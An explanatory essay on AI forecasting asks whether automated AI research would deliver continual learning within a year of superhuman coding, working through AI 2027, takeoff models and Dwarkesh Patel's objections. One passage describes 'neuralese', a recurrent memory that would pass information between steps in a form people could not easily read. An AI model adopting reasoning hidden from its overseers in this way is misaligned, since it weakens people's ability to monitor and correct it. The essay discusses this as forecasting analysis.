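# Would automated AI research bring continual learning within a year of superhuman coding?

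## What superhuman coding, fast takeoff and continual learning mean

Continual learning is a model's ability to keep gaining lasting skills and knowledge from experience after its main training, without losing old ones. People learn this way, which is why an employee is usually more useful after six months than in the first week. The large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents do much less of it, and forecasters disagree by years about when that will change, partly because they disagree about how AI will affect AI research. AI companies already use their own models for much of their programming, and some forecasters think that once AI does all of it, research will speed up so much that advances that now look distant will arrive within about a year.

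Suppose continual learning is ten years away at today's pace, arriving in 2036, and AI takes over all coding at the start of 2028. (In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put his median for full coding automation in mid-2028.) At the start of 2028, eight of the ten years would remain. These are human-only years, the time the same human staff would need to make the advance without the new AI's help. For continual learning to arrive within a year, research would have to run eight times as fast on average. At twice the speed, continual learning would arrive in 2032.

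### How a language model learns, and why it stops

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) used to predict what comes next in a text. Training begins with random weights and an enormous body of text. The network predicts the next word, and the training program compares this prediction with the actual next word, then shifts the weights slightly to make the actual word more likely. This happens trillions of times. AI 2027 (2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI development by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes the early network as having something like reflexes, such as producing "you" after "Pleased to meet". After training on roughly an internet's worth of text, the network holds vast amounts of knowledge and can write in almost anyone's style.

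Further training teaches the model to follow instructions. The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as coding problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

After that, the company freezes the weights and runs copies of the model. It has several reasons to keep them frozen. Many people share one set of weights, so a change that suited one customer would affect all the others, and separate weights for every customer would be expensive to store and run. Updating weights also takes far more memory and computation than running the model does. The company has tested the frozen version and would have to test the model again after each update. Ordinary use seldom shows whether the model did well, since a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. A malicious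 user could also teach the model something harmful.

Another problem is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills while it trains on new ones. In the classic demonstration, in 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that add one to a digit until it got them all right, then trained it only on sums that add two. The network quickly began to fail at the sums it had known. The same weights stored both sets, and training on the second set changed those weights without regard to the first. Mixing old examples in with the new ones prevents much of the forgetting, but this takes far more compute for a model that has learned from most of the internet than for a page of sums.

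### What continual learning would add

In a June essay, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel described how frozen weights limit a model's usefulness (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He sometimes writes essays with a model, passage by passage. The first few paragraphs it drafts are bad, so he rewrites one himself and shows it the result, and its next suggestions are good. But the model loses its grasp of his taste when the session ends, whereas his human editors have become very good by noticing small things over time. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student a single attempt, then sending them away and handing the next student written notes on what went wrong.

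The improvement within Patel's session is in-context learning, which is learning from the text in a model's current input without any change to its weights. It can be quick and subtle, but it lasts only as long as the text stays in the input, which has a limited length. Developers make it last longer by having the model keep notes in files and read them later. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compresses a long session into a summary for the same purpose. Patel found that it would then often undo a hard-won optimization because the summary omitted the reason for it. Notes work best when the lesson is easy to put into words, as it often is in software, and Patel doubts that they will work as well elsewhere.

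Periodic retraining does change the weights. The company gathers new data, which can include records of the model's own work, and trains the model further every few months, weeks or days. In AI 2027, a fictional model called Agent-2 gets new weights every day, trained on data that the previous day's version produced. Lessons learned this way last, but the company chooses which ones to include, the model gets them in bulk some time after the mistakes that prompted them, and each round of training risks making the model forget things it learned before.

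Retraining becomes more like continual learning as the rounds get shorter and draw more on the job at hand. In a reply beneath Patel's essay, one of the AI 2027 authors described extra training runs every week, then every day, with a growing share of on-the-job data. The first version would be "janky", with a more elegant one following some months later. In the same thread, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that models and people differ in degree. In his view, models judge less reliably whether they have done something well and learn less from each experience, but they are improving at both. Patel expects a "broken early version" of continual learning long before anything that learns like a human.

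So the arrival date of continual learning depends on the threshold. Patel sets a demanding one, which is AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person does, in any white-collar work. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. He gives this even odds by 2032, and the AI 2027 author who replied to him gives it even odds by the end of 2028. Because both have put dates on Patel's threshold, "arrival" means reaching it from here on. AI could meet a lower threshold, such as retaining useful lessons from one week to the next, much sooner.

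Two other candidate innovations would test the same forecast. One is human-level data efficiency, the ability to learn as much as a person does from each example. It overlaps with continual learning, since a worker who needs ten thousand corrections will not learn much on the job, but a model could learn efficiently in training and still have frozen weights afterwards. Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations of computation, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon, about three thousand times as much. A model that matched top human efficiency on that budget would be vastly superhuman almost at once. He therefore thinks that AI will probably automate AI research fully before it matches the best humans at learning on the job. In that case, the fast forecast would hold only if the remaining gap then closed within months.

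The other candidate is recurrent internal memory. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the only thing that passes from the network's late layers back to its early ones is the token it has just written. The scenario AI 2027 calculates that with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, whereas the network's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. Feeding that state back directly could pass more than a thousand times more information from step to step, in a form that people could not easily read. The scenario calls this "neuralese". It reports no known use of neuralese by leading companies in 2025, and guesses that the gains were still too small to justify the slower training, since a network that depends on its own previous state can no longer learn from many words of a text in parallel.

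### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, has used two definitions of full coding automation. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines the first, the superhuman coder. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced it with the automated coder as the headline milestone and also gives the tests for the later milestones.

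| Milestone | Meaning | Exact test |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does any coding task of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply | On 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 agents per human research engineer, each completing AI research coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer |
| Automated coder (AC) | A company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than its coding AI | On 5% of the computing power of a present-day company, AI alone would match the output of the human coders working without AI |
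| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Matches the best human researcher in research taste as well as coding, so that AI research can do without humans | In a present-day company, its research taste would equal that of a staff in which everyone was as skilled as the top researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs, though not necessarily all at once |
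| Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do those jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

To meet the SC test, a company with 100 research engineers would need to be able to run 3,000 agents, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. An AC only has to match the coders it replaces, so the AI Futures Project describes SC as "similar but somewhat stronger" in its August 2026 update. A forecast for the year after AC therefore starts from a less capable system than a forecast for the year after SC.

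Neither definition requires research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and interpreting results. Taste is valuable because researchers never have enough experiment compute, the computing power a company sets aside for testing ideas rather than for training or serving its main model. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* explains that an experiment in this field means training a new model from scratch to see whether a change to the training process helped. A researcher who picks better experiments makes more progress with the same compute.

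In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) argue that AI should master coding before research because of the training material available. Code is abundant, and a program either passes its tests or fails them, so a company can generate practice problems and score the solutions automatically. Good research decisions leave fewer records, and it may take months to learn whether a direction was worth pursuing.

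The order is a judgment about likelihood, and the gap could be small. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR or very close to one. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, does not treat coding and taste as separate skills in the forecasting model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The AI Futures Project also cites a little direct evidence, preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 equalled "expert humans" in research taste on verifiable tasks. But companies can train models most easily on verifiable tasks, so the result is least informative about the slow, hard-to-score decisions that were the reason for expecting taste to lag.

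### Uplift, takeoff and "the same year"

Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up work compared with humans alone. Coding uplift measures this for programming, while research uplift measures it for progress in AI software as a whole, including the time spent waiting for experiments to finish. In AI 2027's example, a research uplift of 1.5 means that a company gets as far in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The two figures can differ widely, because an engineer whose AI writes an experiment in a minute may still wait days for the result. The factor of eight in the opening case is a research uplift.

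Takeoff is the period from full coding automation to TED-AI or superintelligence. Eli Lifland, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, counts it as fast if AI gets from AC to ASI in under a year. METR measures takeoff from SAR, a later milestone, so its definition covers a shorter period. A fast takeoff would nearly require continual learning, because an AI that outperformed top experts at almost all remote work would need to learn on the job or have an equally good substitute. Kokotajlo thinks that large file systems, regular weight updates and quickly built training tasks might compensate for the lack of continual learning while AI automates its own research. Continual learning could also arrive within a year of full coding automation even if takeoff were slow.

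The phrase "the same year" comes from the reply to Patel. Its author expected a superhuman coder in early 2028 and wrote that innovations which feel as if they belong in 2032 would "instead come later that same year". From here on, "within a year" means within twelve months of coding automation. A calendar year would be an uneven test, because it would leave eleven months for the rest if coding were automated in January but only a few weeks if it were automated in November. The two readings hardly differ for a start in early 2028. Under the twelve-month reading, coding automation in September 2028 and continual learning in June 2029 would count as a success for the forecast.

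The start of the twelve months may be hard to date. A reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on the forum LessWrong asked how anyone would know that the AC milestone had arrived, since there might never be a moment when companies clearly preferred to lay off their engineers rather than give up AI. No company is likely to test that choice. If observers can date AC only to within six months, they will sometimes be unable to tell whether continual learning came ten or sixteen months after it.

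## The case for compression: the same research done many times faster

In arguing that continual learning would arrive quickly, Daniel Kokotajlo concedes that it and data efficiency are especially plausible limits of current AI. Most talk about such limits had not impressed him, he wrote in December 2025 in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, because the field had spent ten years overcoming one supposed limit after another. He thought there had been some progress on these two but could not say how much, and he would not have been very surprised if it was a small fraction of the distance to human level. He also found it plausible that human-level continual learning was only a few years away, but wrote, "I just don't know."

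He can leave that open because he is not sure that AI needs either ability to speed up AI research dramatically. People at Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting some speed-up. He thinks that vastly scaled-up versions of current systems, trained on much more varied and much longer tasks, could quite plausibly automate all or almost all of research. A company could pool the lessons of every agent it had deployed, which might make up for how little each agent learns from one example. Similarly, file systems and frequent weight updates might substitute for continual learning. He expects paradigm shifts of this kind to "start to happen soon after" automation has sped up research.

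On this view, companies can automate research without continual learning, and the automated research then produces it. Patel disagrees because he finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn will work out how to build it. Kokotajlo's argument also depends on continual learning being a problem that more of the usual research can solve. If it required something that extra coding and experiments do not supply, a general speed-up would not bring it much closer.

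Kokotajlo put no number on "soon", but a commenter on Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives one. The commenter supposes that continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace of algorithmic progress. They also suppose that, a few years from now, a future Claude model can do basically all coding and is pretty good at analysing experiment results and suggesting ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to find out what it contributed. The commenter reasons that the 5 to 15 years then remaining would shrink to 1 to 3. The agents would "just have to accelerate the usual process of AI R&D significantly", without needing any special insight into learning.

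Both ends of that range imply a research uplift of 5, which would turn ten remaining years into two. The example therefore supports "within a year" only at the most favourable end, where continual learning is at most about five years of human-only research away when AI takes over the coding. The AI in the example also analyses results and proposes the next experiment, both parts of research taste, which an automated coder doesn't need.

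The commenter also explains how a company might manage until then. An AI may need a thousand times as much data as a person to become good at something, but tens of thousands of copies can gather data at once. Together, they could notice which skill they lacked, build training tasks for it and update the model. For example, 20,000 copies would collect experience 20,000 times as fast as one person and need 1,000 times as much of it, so they would acquire the skill 20 times as fast. The commenter concedes that this works only where copies can have the experience in parallel, and gives winning a war as an example of a skill they could not learn this way. AI research seems to be a mixed case, because a company can run many small experiments at once but only a few large training runs.

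### How learning improves in the AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027 gives a timeline for this speedup in a fictional scenario. In early 2026, AI makes research at the leading company, OpenBrain, 1.5 times as fast. By January 2027, the latest version of its model Agent-1 can double the pace of algorithmic progress, and its successor, Agent-2, can triple it. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at the company. Agent-2 learns through the daily retraining described earlier.

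In March 2027, thousands of Agent-2 copies help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. The first is neuralese, together with a long-term memory made of bundles of vectors (lists of numbers) instead of written notes. An agent uses some of these memory banks for a single task and shares others with every agent in the same company or occupation. The second is a more efficient form of iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain spends extra computation to get better work out of a model, for example by letting it think for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best results. It then trains a new model to reach the same results with less computation, and repeats the process with the new model. Early versions had worked for years on mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. By this point in the story, models judge less clear-cut work well enough for OpenBrain to use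 the method on many other tasks.

Agent-3, the model with both improvements, is the superhuman coder. So in the scenario, the first big advances in memory and learning come before full coding automation and help cause it. OpenBrain makes these advances at a research uplift of about 3, with its human scientists still in charge. This complicates the claim that continual learning would follow superhuman coding, because some of what Patel wants from continual learning might arrive earlier, in pieces.

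Agent-3 still falls well short of a human learner. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times normal speed, yet its research goes only four times faster. It uses the copies to build training tasks for the skills Agent-3 lacks. In one kind of task, a thousand copies receive a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research challenges, and are scored on how impressive their progress is.

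In the version of the scenario where the company keeps racing, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in August 2027 and superintelligence in December, nine months after the superhuman coder. The comment beneath *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes how learning changes partway through 2027, from ever more frequent retraining to something "more principled and paradigm-shifting and human-like". The scenario's authors imagined that data efficiency would start 2027 at about its 2025 level and end the year above the human level.

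This is only one scenario, written to be concrete, and its authors thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, the nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence would become almost four years.

### Human-only years and research uplift

The speed of the scenario's later months comes from the takeoff forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with it. For each pair of milestones, they estimated how many years humans would need to get from one to the other without AI help, with staff and computing power held fixed. They also estimated how much AI would speed up research at each milestone, then ran a simulation in which the speedup rose gradually from the first value to the second.

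Eli Lifland gave a simple version of the calculation on Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast, AXRP, in the episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. As he recalled it, humans would take about 3 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and the superhuman coder makes research 5 times as fast, so the step takes three fifths of a year. The published forecast starts from a longer human-only time but arrives at a shorter step. Its table includes another milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as that researcher exceeds the median one.

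| Step | Human-only years, median (80% range) | Research uplift, start to end | Simulated time, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Four years at a constant uplift of 5 would take 0.8 years. The simulated time is shorter because the uplift keeps climbing as the AI improves. If it rises by the same ratio for each equal share of the work, the time is

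T = (R/s) × (1 − 1/k) / ln k,

where R is the number of human-only years, s is the starting uplift and k is the final uplift divided by the starting one. For the step from SC to SAR, R = 4, s = 5 and k = 5, which gives 0.40 years. The 15% chance that there is no gap to cross brings the median down to roughly 0.3. The same formula gives 0.30 years from SAR to SIAR and 0.16 from SIAR to ASI, in line with the published values.

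The medians add up to 118 years of human-only research done in about nine months. The full simulation gave a longer median of thirteen months from superhuman coder to superintelligence, because each step has a long tail of slow outcomes that adding medians leaves out. Its 80% range ran from three months to more than seventy years. Training compute stayed fixed throughout, so all the progress had to come from better software.

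The starting uplift of 5 is based on guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times as fast, then considered how research teams could use the faster coding. Teams could, for example, give all the chips to the most valuable project for a while, or catch bugs before an experiment ran. Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned a modest gain to each such change and multiplied the gains together to get 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. They settled on 5.

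For continual learning, the most informative part is how they reached 4 human-only years. They considered several reasons why a superhuman coder might not yet be a superhuman researcher. It might only need new training tasks, which human engineers could build in about 2 years, or about 5 if the tasks took much more computation to train on. They also gave a 30% chance that the obstacle would be a scientific problem, such as data efficiency. Research science may require learning from few examples in a way research engineering does not, and better training tasks might not provide this ability if it depends on the network's design and learning algorithm. They guessed that humans would solve such a problem in about 5 years, with an 80% range of 2 to 15, because comparable barriers in the past decade had taken years, not decades, to overcome.

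Continual learning at Patel's threshold looks like that scientific case. At a constant uplift of 5, the central guess is one year, with a range from about five months to three years. If the uplift rises to 25 along the way, the central guess falls to six months and the top of the range to a year and a half. "Within a year" is therefore a fair reading of what Kokotajlo and Lifland believed in April 2025, but even on their numbers a difficult version of the problem would take longer.

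The result depends heavily on the human-only years, which nobody has a good way to measure. Lifland told AXRP that this was probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask the question. Kokotajlo based some of the estimates on his own ideas, and Lifland extrapolated from those to the later milestones. The upper limit for the last step is a million years, so the extrapolation rules out very little.

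Dividing the human-only time by the uplift is sound, provided that the human-only and AI-assisted research start from the same point. Research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, but a company with an uplift of 5 still moves through the same problems, including the harder ones, five times as fast as its staff would alone. AI 2027 illustrates this with an uplift of 100. If human researchers would have run into hard limits after 5 to 10 more years, the company would reach the same limits after 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off. An estimate of the human-only years to continual learning therefore has to include any slowdown the human researchers would have met along the way.

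### What it takes to fit ten years into one

Suppose, for illustration, that on the day AI takes over all coding, human researchers working without AI would need ten more years to achieve continual learning. A constant fivefold speedup in research would cut that to two years, and a constant tenfold speedup would cut it to one.

An uplift that grows can start lower. Let it begin at s and grow exponentially at rate g. After T years the company has done

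s(e^(gT) − 1)/g

human-only years of research. Setting this equal to the R years required and solving for T gives

T = ln(1 + gR/s)/g.

With R = 10, s = 5 and a doubling every six months, g is ln 2/0.5, or about 1.39 per year, and T is about 0.96 years. The uplift is almost 19 when continual learning arrives. If the uplift doubles only once a year, T is 1.25 years. If it doubles every six months but starts at 2, T is about 1.5 years.

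So ten years of research fit into one only if the uplift keeps growing after coding is automated. If it starts at 5 and doubles every six months, the company completes 3.6 human-only years of work in the first six months and 7.2, two thirds of the year's total, in the next six. AI has already replaced human coders by then, so the growth has to come from something else, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most of it to come from better research taste. Whether each improvement in taste would speed up the next enough to sustain that growth is a separate dispute.

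The amount of research left at the start matters just as much. Under the same growth, research that would take humans alone five years takes about seven and a half months, and fifteen years' worth takes a little over fourteen months. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel estimated that human-level continual learning might need another 5 to 10 years, which means the end of 2030 to the end of 2035. If AI took over coding in mid-2028, 2.5 to 7.5 of those years would remain. With research going five times faster, that work would take six to eighteen months. Someone could accept Patel's view of how hard the problem is and still reach the fast forecast, or come close to it, by also accepting a fivefold speedup.

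That division makes the times a little too short. Patel was estimating calendar years, during which companies hire more researchers and buy more chips. The human-only years in the takeoff forecast assume a fixed staff and fixed hardware, so the same advance would take longer, and 7.5 calendar years might correspond to 10 or more human-only years. Research uplift also applies only to software. AI 2027 attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. If continual learning depended equally on both, a software uplift of 5 with unchanged growth in computing power would make overall progress about 3 times as fast, the average of 5 and 1. The 2.5 to 7.5 years would then shrink to between ten months and two and a half years.

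The right adjustment depends on what continual learning still needs. The scenario's definition of algorithmic progress includes paradigm shifts, such as the move from game-playing systems to language models. If continual learning needs a new idea of that kind, which researchers could test on small models, nearly all of the uplift would apply to it. Much less of the uplift would apply if it mainly needs larger models or more memory per user.

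### How long the forecasters expect takeoff to last

Kokotajlo and Lifland have both become more cautious about takeoff since April 2025. Their December 2025 model has a slower median takeoff than the model behind the scenario, though it still gives a 38% probability that takeoff from SC to ASI is as fast as the earlier median. Lifland adjusted the model's output to get his own view and gave further estimates on AXRP in early 2026.

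| Forecast | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | SC to ASI | Median about 1 year |
| December 2025 model, with Lifland's inputs | AC to ASI | 26% within 1 year, 43% within 3 years |
| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | AC to ASI | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 years |
| Lifland, early 2026 | AC to TED-AI | Median about 1.25 years |
| Lifland, early 2026 | AC to ASI | Median about 2 years, 80th percentile about 10 years |

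Part of the change from one year to two comes from starting at AC, the weaker milestone, but the long tail is just as important. Lifland gives about a 20% chance that superintelligence would take ten years or more after AI takes over coding. "My 80th percentile is 10 years," he told Filan, adding that it might be a bit more.

Lifland's adjustments to the model made takeoff faster, mainly for two reasons. First, the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to speed up than software, but he thought a year might be enough for them to matter, which accounts for much of the increase in the three-year probability from 43% to 60%. Second, he expected companies with vast amounts of AI labour to shift towards research that needs less experiment compute. This applies directly to continual learning, since a company that wanted it could favour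 approaches that small experiments can test.

Kokotajlo said his view of takeoff was similar to Lifland's, after adjusting for their different inputs. He too moved some probability from the slow end of the model's range to the fast end. But he trusted the model less on takeoff than on when coding would be automated, and he expected little new evidence about takeoff in the following year. The group has since changed the model to account for training time, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

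Subtracting one published median date from another can badly overstate how long these forecasters expect takeoff to last. Lifland's medians for the automated coder and TED-AI were 2032 and 2035, three years apart, but his median for the time between them was 1.25 years. His forecasts for both dates have long tails, which pull the medians further apart than the length of a typical takeoff.

These estimates put some limits on a forecast of continual learning, though none of them is one. TED-AI and superintelligence would both need continual learning or an equally good substitute, so Lifland's 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of AC is roughly his minimum chance of having continual learning or a substitute by then. His median of 1.25 years to TED-AI implies a somewhat under half chance that it arrives within the year. The chance of continual learning would be higher if it could arrive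 while AI was still worse than top experts at other things, and lower if a substitute could succeed in its place. Lifland's numbers fit a forecast near even odds better than a confident prediction in either direction.

If both arrive during takeoff, continual learning will probably come well before superintelligence, because it is one ability that humans already have, while superintelligence is far beyond human level. In the April 2025 forecast, overcoming a scientific obstacle such as data efficiency would take human researchers about 5 years without AI, compared with well over 100 years for the whole distance to superintelligence.

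This does not bring the date forward proportionally, because the uplift is lowest at the start of takeoff, so an advance needed early is sped up the least. Going by the forecast's medians, the step from SC to SAR contains only about 3% of the human-only years but takes around 40% of the calendar time. Later, at an uplift of 250, the same five human-only years would take about a week.

### Why early coding automation goes with fast takeoff

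In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts, the sooner coding is automated, the faster later progress is likely to be. Lifland explained on AXRP that forecasters do not know how much capability a given amount of computing power and algorithmic progress will produce. If companies automated coding within a year, it would have taken relatively little of either, and the remaining progress would probably take relatively little too. Kokotajlo and Lifland had reasoned similarly in the takeoff forecast, which assumed a superhuman coder in March 2027. They thought most of the barriers that could keep AI from becoming a superhuman researcher that year would also have kept it from becoming a superhuman coder.

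The later model contains the same link. Research uplift accelerates at least as aggressively as in the model behind the scenario in 17% of all its simulations, and in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that this is partly by design, because its authors specified a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste. The rise from 17% to 35% reflects the strength of that assumed correlation and the effects of their other inputs, so it is not separate evidence that the link exists.

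Kokotajlo himself was not sure that the link is correct. If coding automation came late, companies would already have vast amounts of computing power, and the first methods to achieve it would probably use that power inefficiently. The automated researchers would then have many inefficiencies to fix and plenty of chips to work with, so takeoff could be extremely fast. Lifland's forecast for the 2030s implies a slower takeoff, because he expects growth in both computing power and research staff to slow sharply if AI has not automated much by then.

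Lifland's 30% for a one-year takeoff averages over every date at which coding automation might come, and his median for that date was 2032. The reply to Patel assumed an early start. If Lifland is right about the link between early starts and fast takeoffs, his own views imply odds above 30% in that case.

For continual learning, a later start also has an opposite effect. Human researchers keep working on the problem until AI takes over the coding, so the later that happens, the less work is left for the AI. In the opening case, eight years of human-only research remain at the start of 2028, and an uplift of 5 shortens them to 1.6 years. If coding were automated at the start of 2033 instead, only three years would remain, and the same uplift would shorten them to about seven months.

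## The opposing case: models that lack continual learning will not discover it

Dividing the remaining years of research by an uplift assumes that AI can speed up work on continual learning as much as it speeds up everything else. Dwarkesh Patel doubts this, because the systems doing the research would lack the ability they were trying to build. He made his case in two essays in 2025 and had changed parts of it by mid-2026.

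### Why jobs require it

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist expected AI to take a long time to do her job, which had recently involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that a company could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed why people are worth employing. Her lab prepares its slides in its own way, and other labs have different small tasks. A person learns each task from a few remarks and some practice, so nobody has to build a training pipeline for it. He thinks most jobs involve a hundred such tasks a day, and that they change from day to day.

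He therefore expects little from current models if they never learn to do this. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared, and that more data on each job would have made little difference. The Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken had told him that AI would automate white-collar work within five years even if progress stalled, because companies could easily collect data on the tasks.

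Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of Patel's essay but doubted that learning is usually the main limit. For Patel's podcasting chores, he thought ordinary extra training with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, and that a model could run the training itself. Companies had not turned this into a feature that was easy to use. In software engineering, the models of June 2025 could not match a person who had three hours for a task, typically because they got confused or handled long sequences of steps badly. Greenblatt guessed companies had neglected learning on the job because other improvements were easier to make.

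His example is dated, and the reason behind it may weaken as models improve. A new employee learns little about a job in three hours but a lot in three months. As models become able to handle longer projects, they will more often fail because they don't learn along the way.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Patel gave up on existing tools too early. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he suggests starting each writing session with a curated set of Patel's past edits. To stop Claude Code from undoing an optimization, he would explain the reason for it in a code comment, as human programmers do, so that the model sees it before making changes. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site argued that Claude Code took serious engineering, and that without tools like it, people would have wrongly concluded that the models were useless for programming. The reader added that other jobs may need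 a similar investment. But these fixes work only for lessons that someone can write down or show in examples, and Patel's complaint is mostly about lessons that can't be taught that way.

### Does discovering an ability require having it?

Supporters of the fast forecast described a plan to Patel in which companies would train models on one skill after another until they had a superhuman AI researcher. A million copies of this "automated Ilya", named after the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, would then work out how AI can learn from experience. Patel objected, comparing the plan to a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. Humans have struggled with the learning problem for "the better part of a century", and he found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve it.

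Patel's argument assumes, without saying so, that a researcher must have an ability in order to discover how to build it. This is generally false. People who cannot fly designed aeroplanes, and programmers who were mediocre at chess wrote programs that beat the world champion. Evolution does not learn from experience as a person does, yet it produced brains that do. Patel makes a similar point himself in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks evolution probably found the brain's equivalent of loss functions, which define what counts as an error for a learning system, while the learning happens within a lifetime.

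Readers of that essay argued about the premise on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. One called the companies' plan circular. Another answered that an inefficient learner stumbling on an efficient way to learn would be "just an expensive search", not a contradiction. The first replied that evolution had succeeded by building a different kind of thing, not by running an inefficient system harder. But automated researchers could also build a different kind of thing, since their job would be to design and test new systems.

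The long history of failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Human researchers learn continually and still have not worked out how to build that ability, so having it evidently gives them little insight into how it works. For most of the century, they also lacked the computing power to test their ideas on large networks.

A narrower and more plausible premise is that research is itself a job people learn by doing. Someone who has spent two years on a problem remembers which approaches failed and has a sense of which results to trust. A model that starts each session from notes may repeat old mistakes and miss the significance of a strange result. If so, models without continual learning would be poor at any long research project, including the effort to develop continual learning.

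*An AI Skeptic's Case for Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that models have a long-term memory problem but replies that the people improving them do not. The humans would choose the research directions and remember what had failed, while the models wrote the code, ran the experiments and helped analyse the results. This arrangement needs only an automated coder. It also removes most of the paradox, because the models would just have to speed up a process that already works.

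However, this reply implies a smaller speedup. If humans have to keep directing the work, research uplift should stay close to its starting value instead of growing as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. So the forecast can still hold with human direction if continual learning is already fairly close when AI takes over the coding. If it is further away, AI also has to develop research taste, and Patel's doubt about models that cannot accumulate experience applies again.

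*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, explains how this could slow automated researchers down. Forethought expects AI to match human researchers while still needing much more data than they do to learn something new. The AI would understand today's methods because it had trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them, but no such literature would exist for a method it had just invented. Adding its own paper on the method to the training data would help only a little, because these models learn poorly from a few examples. The AI could therefore be worse than humans at using the techniques it invented, even if it matched them on existing ones.

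Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". It would probably apply to a new way of learning, since existing text does not cover that sort of change. But Forethought thinks companies can deal with it, either by having models generate a large, varied set of examples for each new technique or by improving how well models learn from their current input. Progress would be slower than otherwise but could still accelerate, and the tax would disappear once models learned about as efficiently as people. On this account, weak learning would delay the discovery of continual learning but not prevent it.

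Estimates of the delay vary. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* expects that if current methods stopped improving, companies would spend a few months trying out the alternatives they already had. Patel cites a slower precedent, the two years OpenAI took to get from GPT-4 to o1, its first reasoning model. The main idea behind o1, training on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, seems simple in retrospect. Mowshowitz thinks that most of the two years went on having the idea and committing to it, and that turning a known idea into a working model took about four months. Faster coding would mainly shorten those four months, while Patel's doubt is about the rest of the two years.

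He had become less categorical by June 2026. In *The data black hole*, he again described the plan to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers fix the models' need for so much data, but this time he left the question of whether they could to a future essay. He criticised both people who dismiss the idea that AI could speed up AI research and people who "just assume that God pops out the other end".

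### What the companies' spending shows

Patel also thinks the companies' behaviour supports him. They pay for large numbers of training environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises one skill, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this spending is pointless, and if they won't, then AI that can do most human work is not close. He adds that a company doesn't need a model that makes good PowerPoint slides in order to automate the work of a top AI researcher like Ilya Sutskever.

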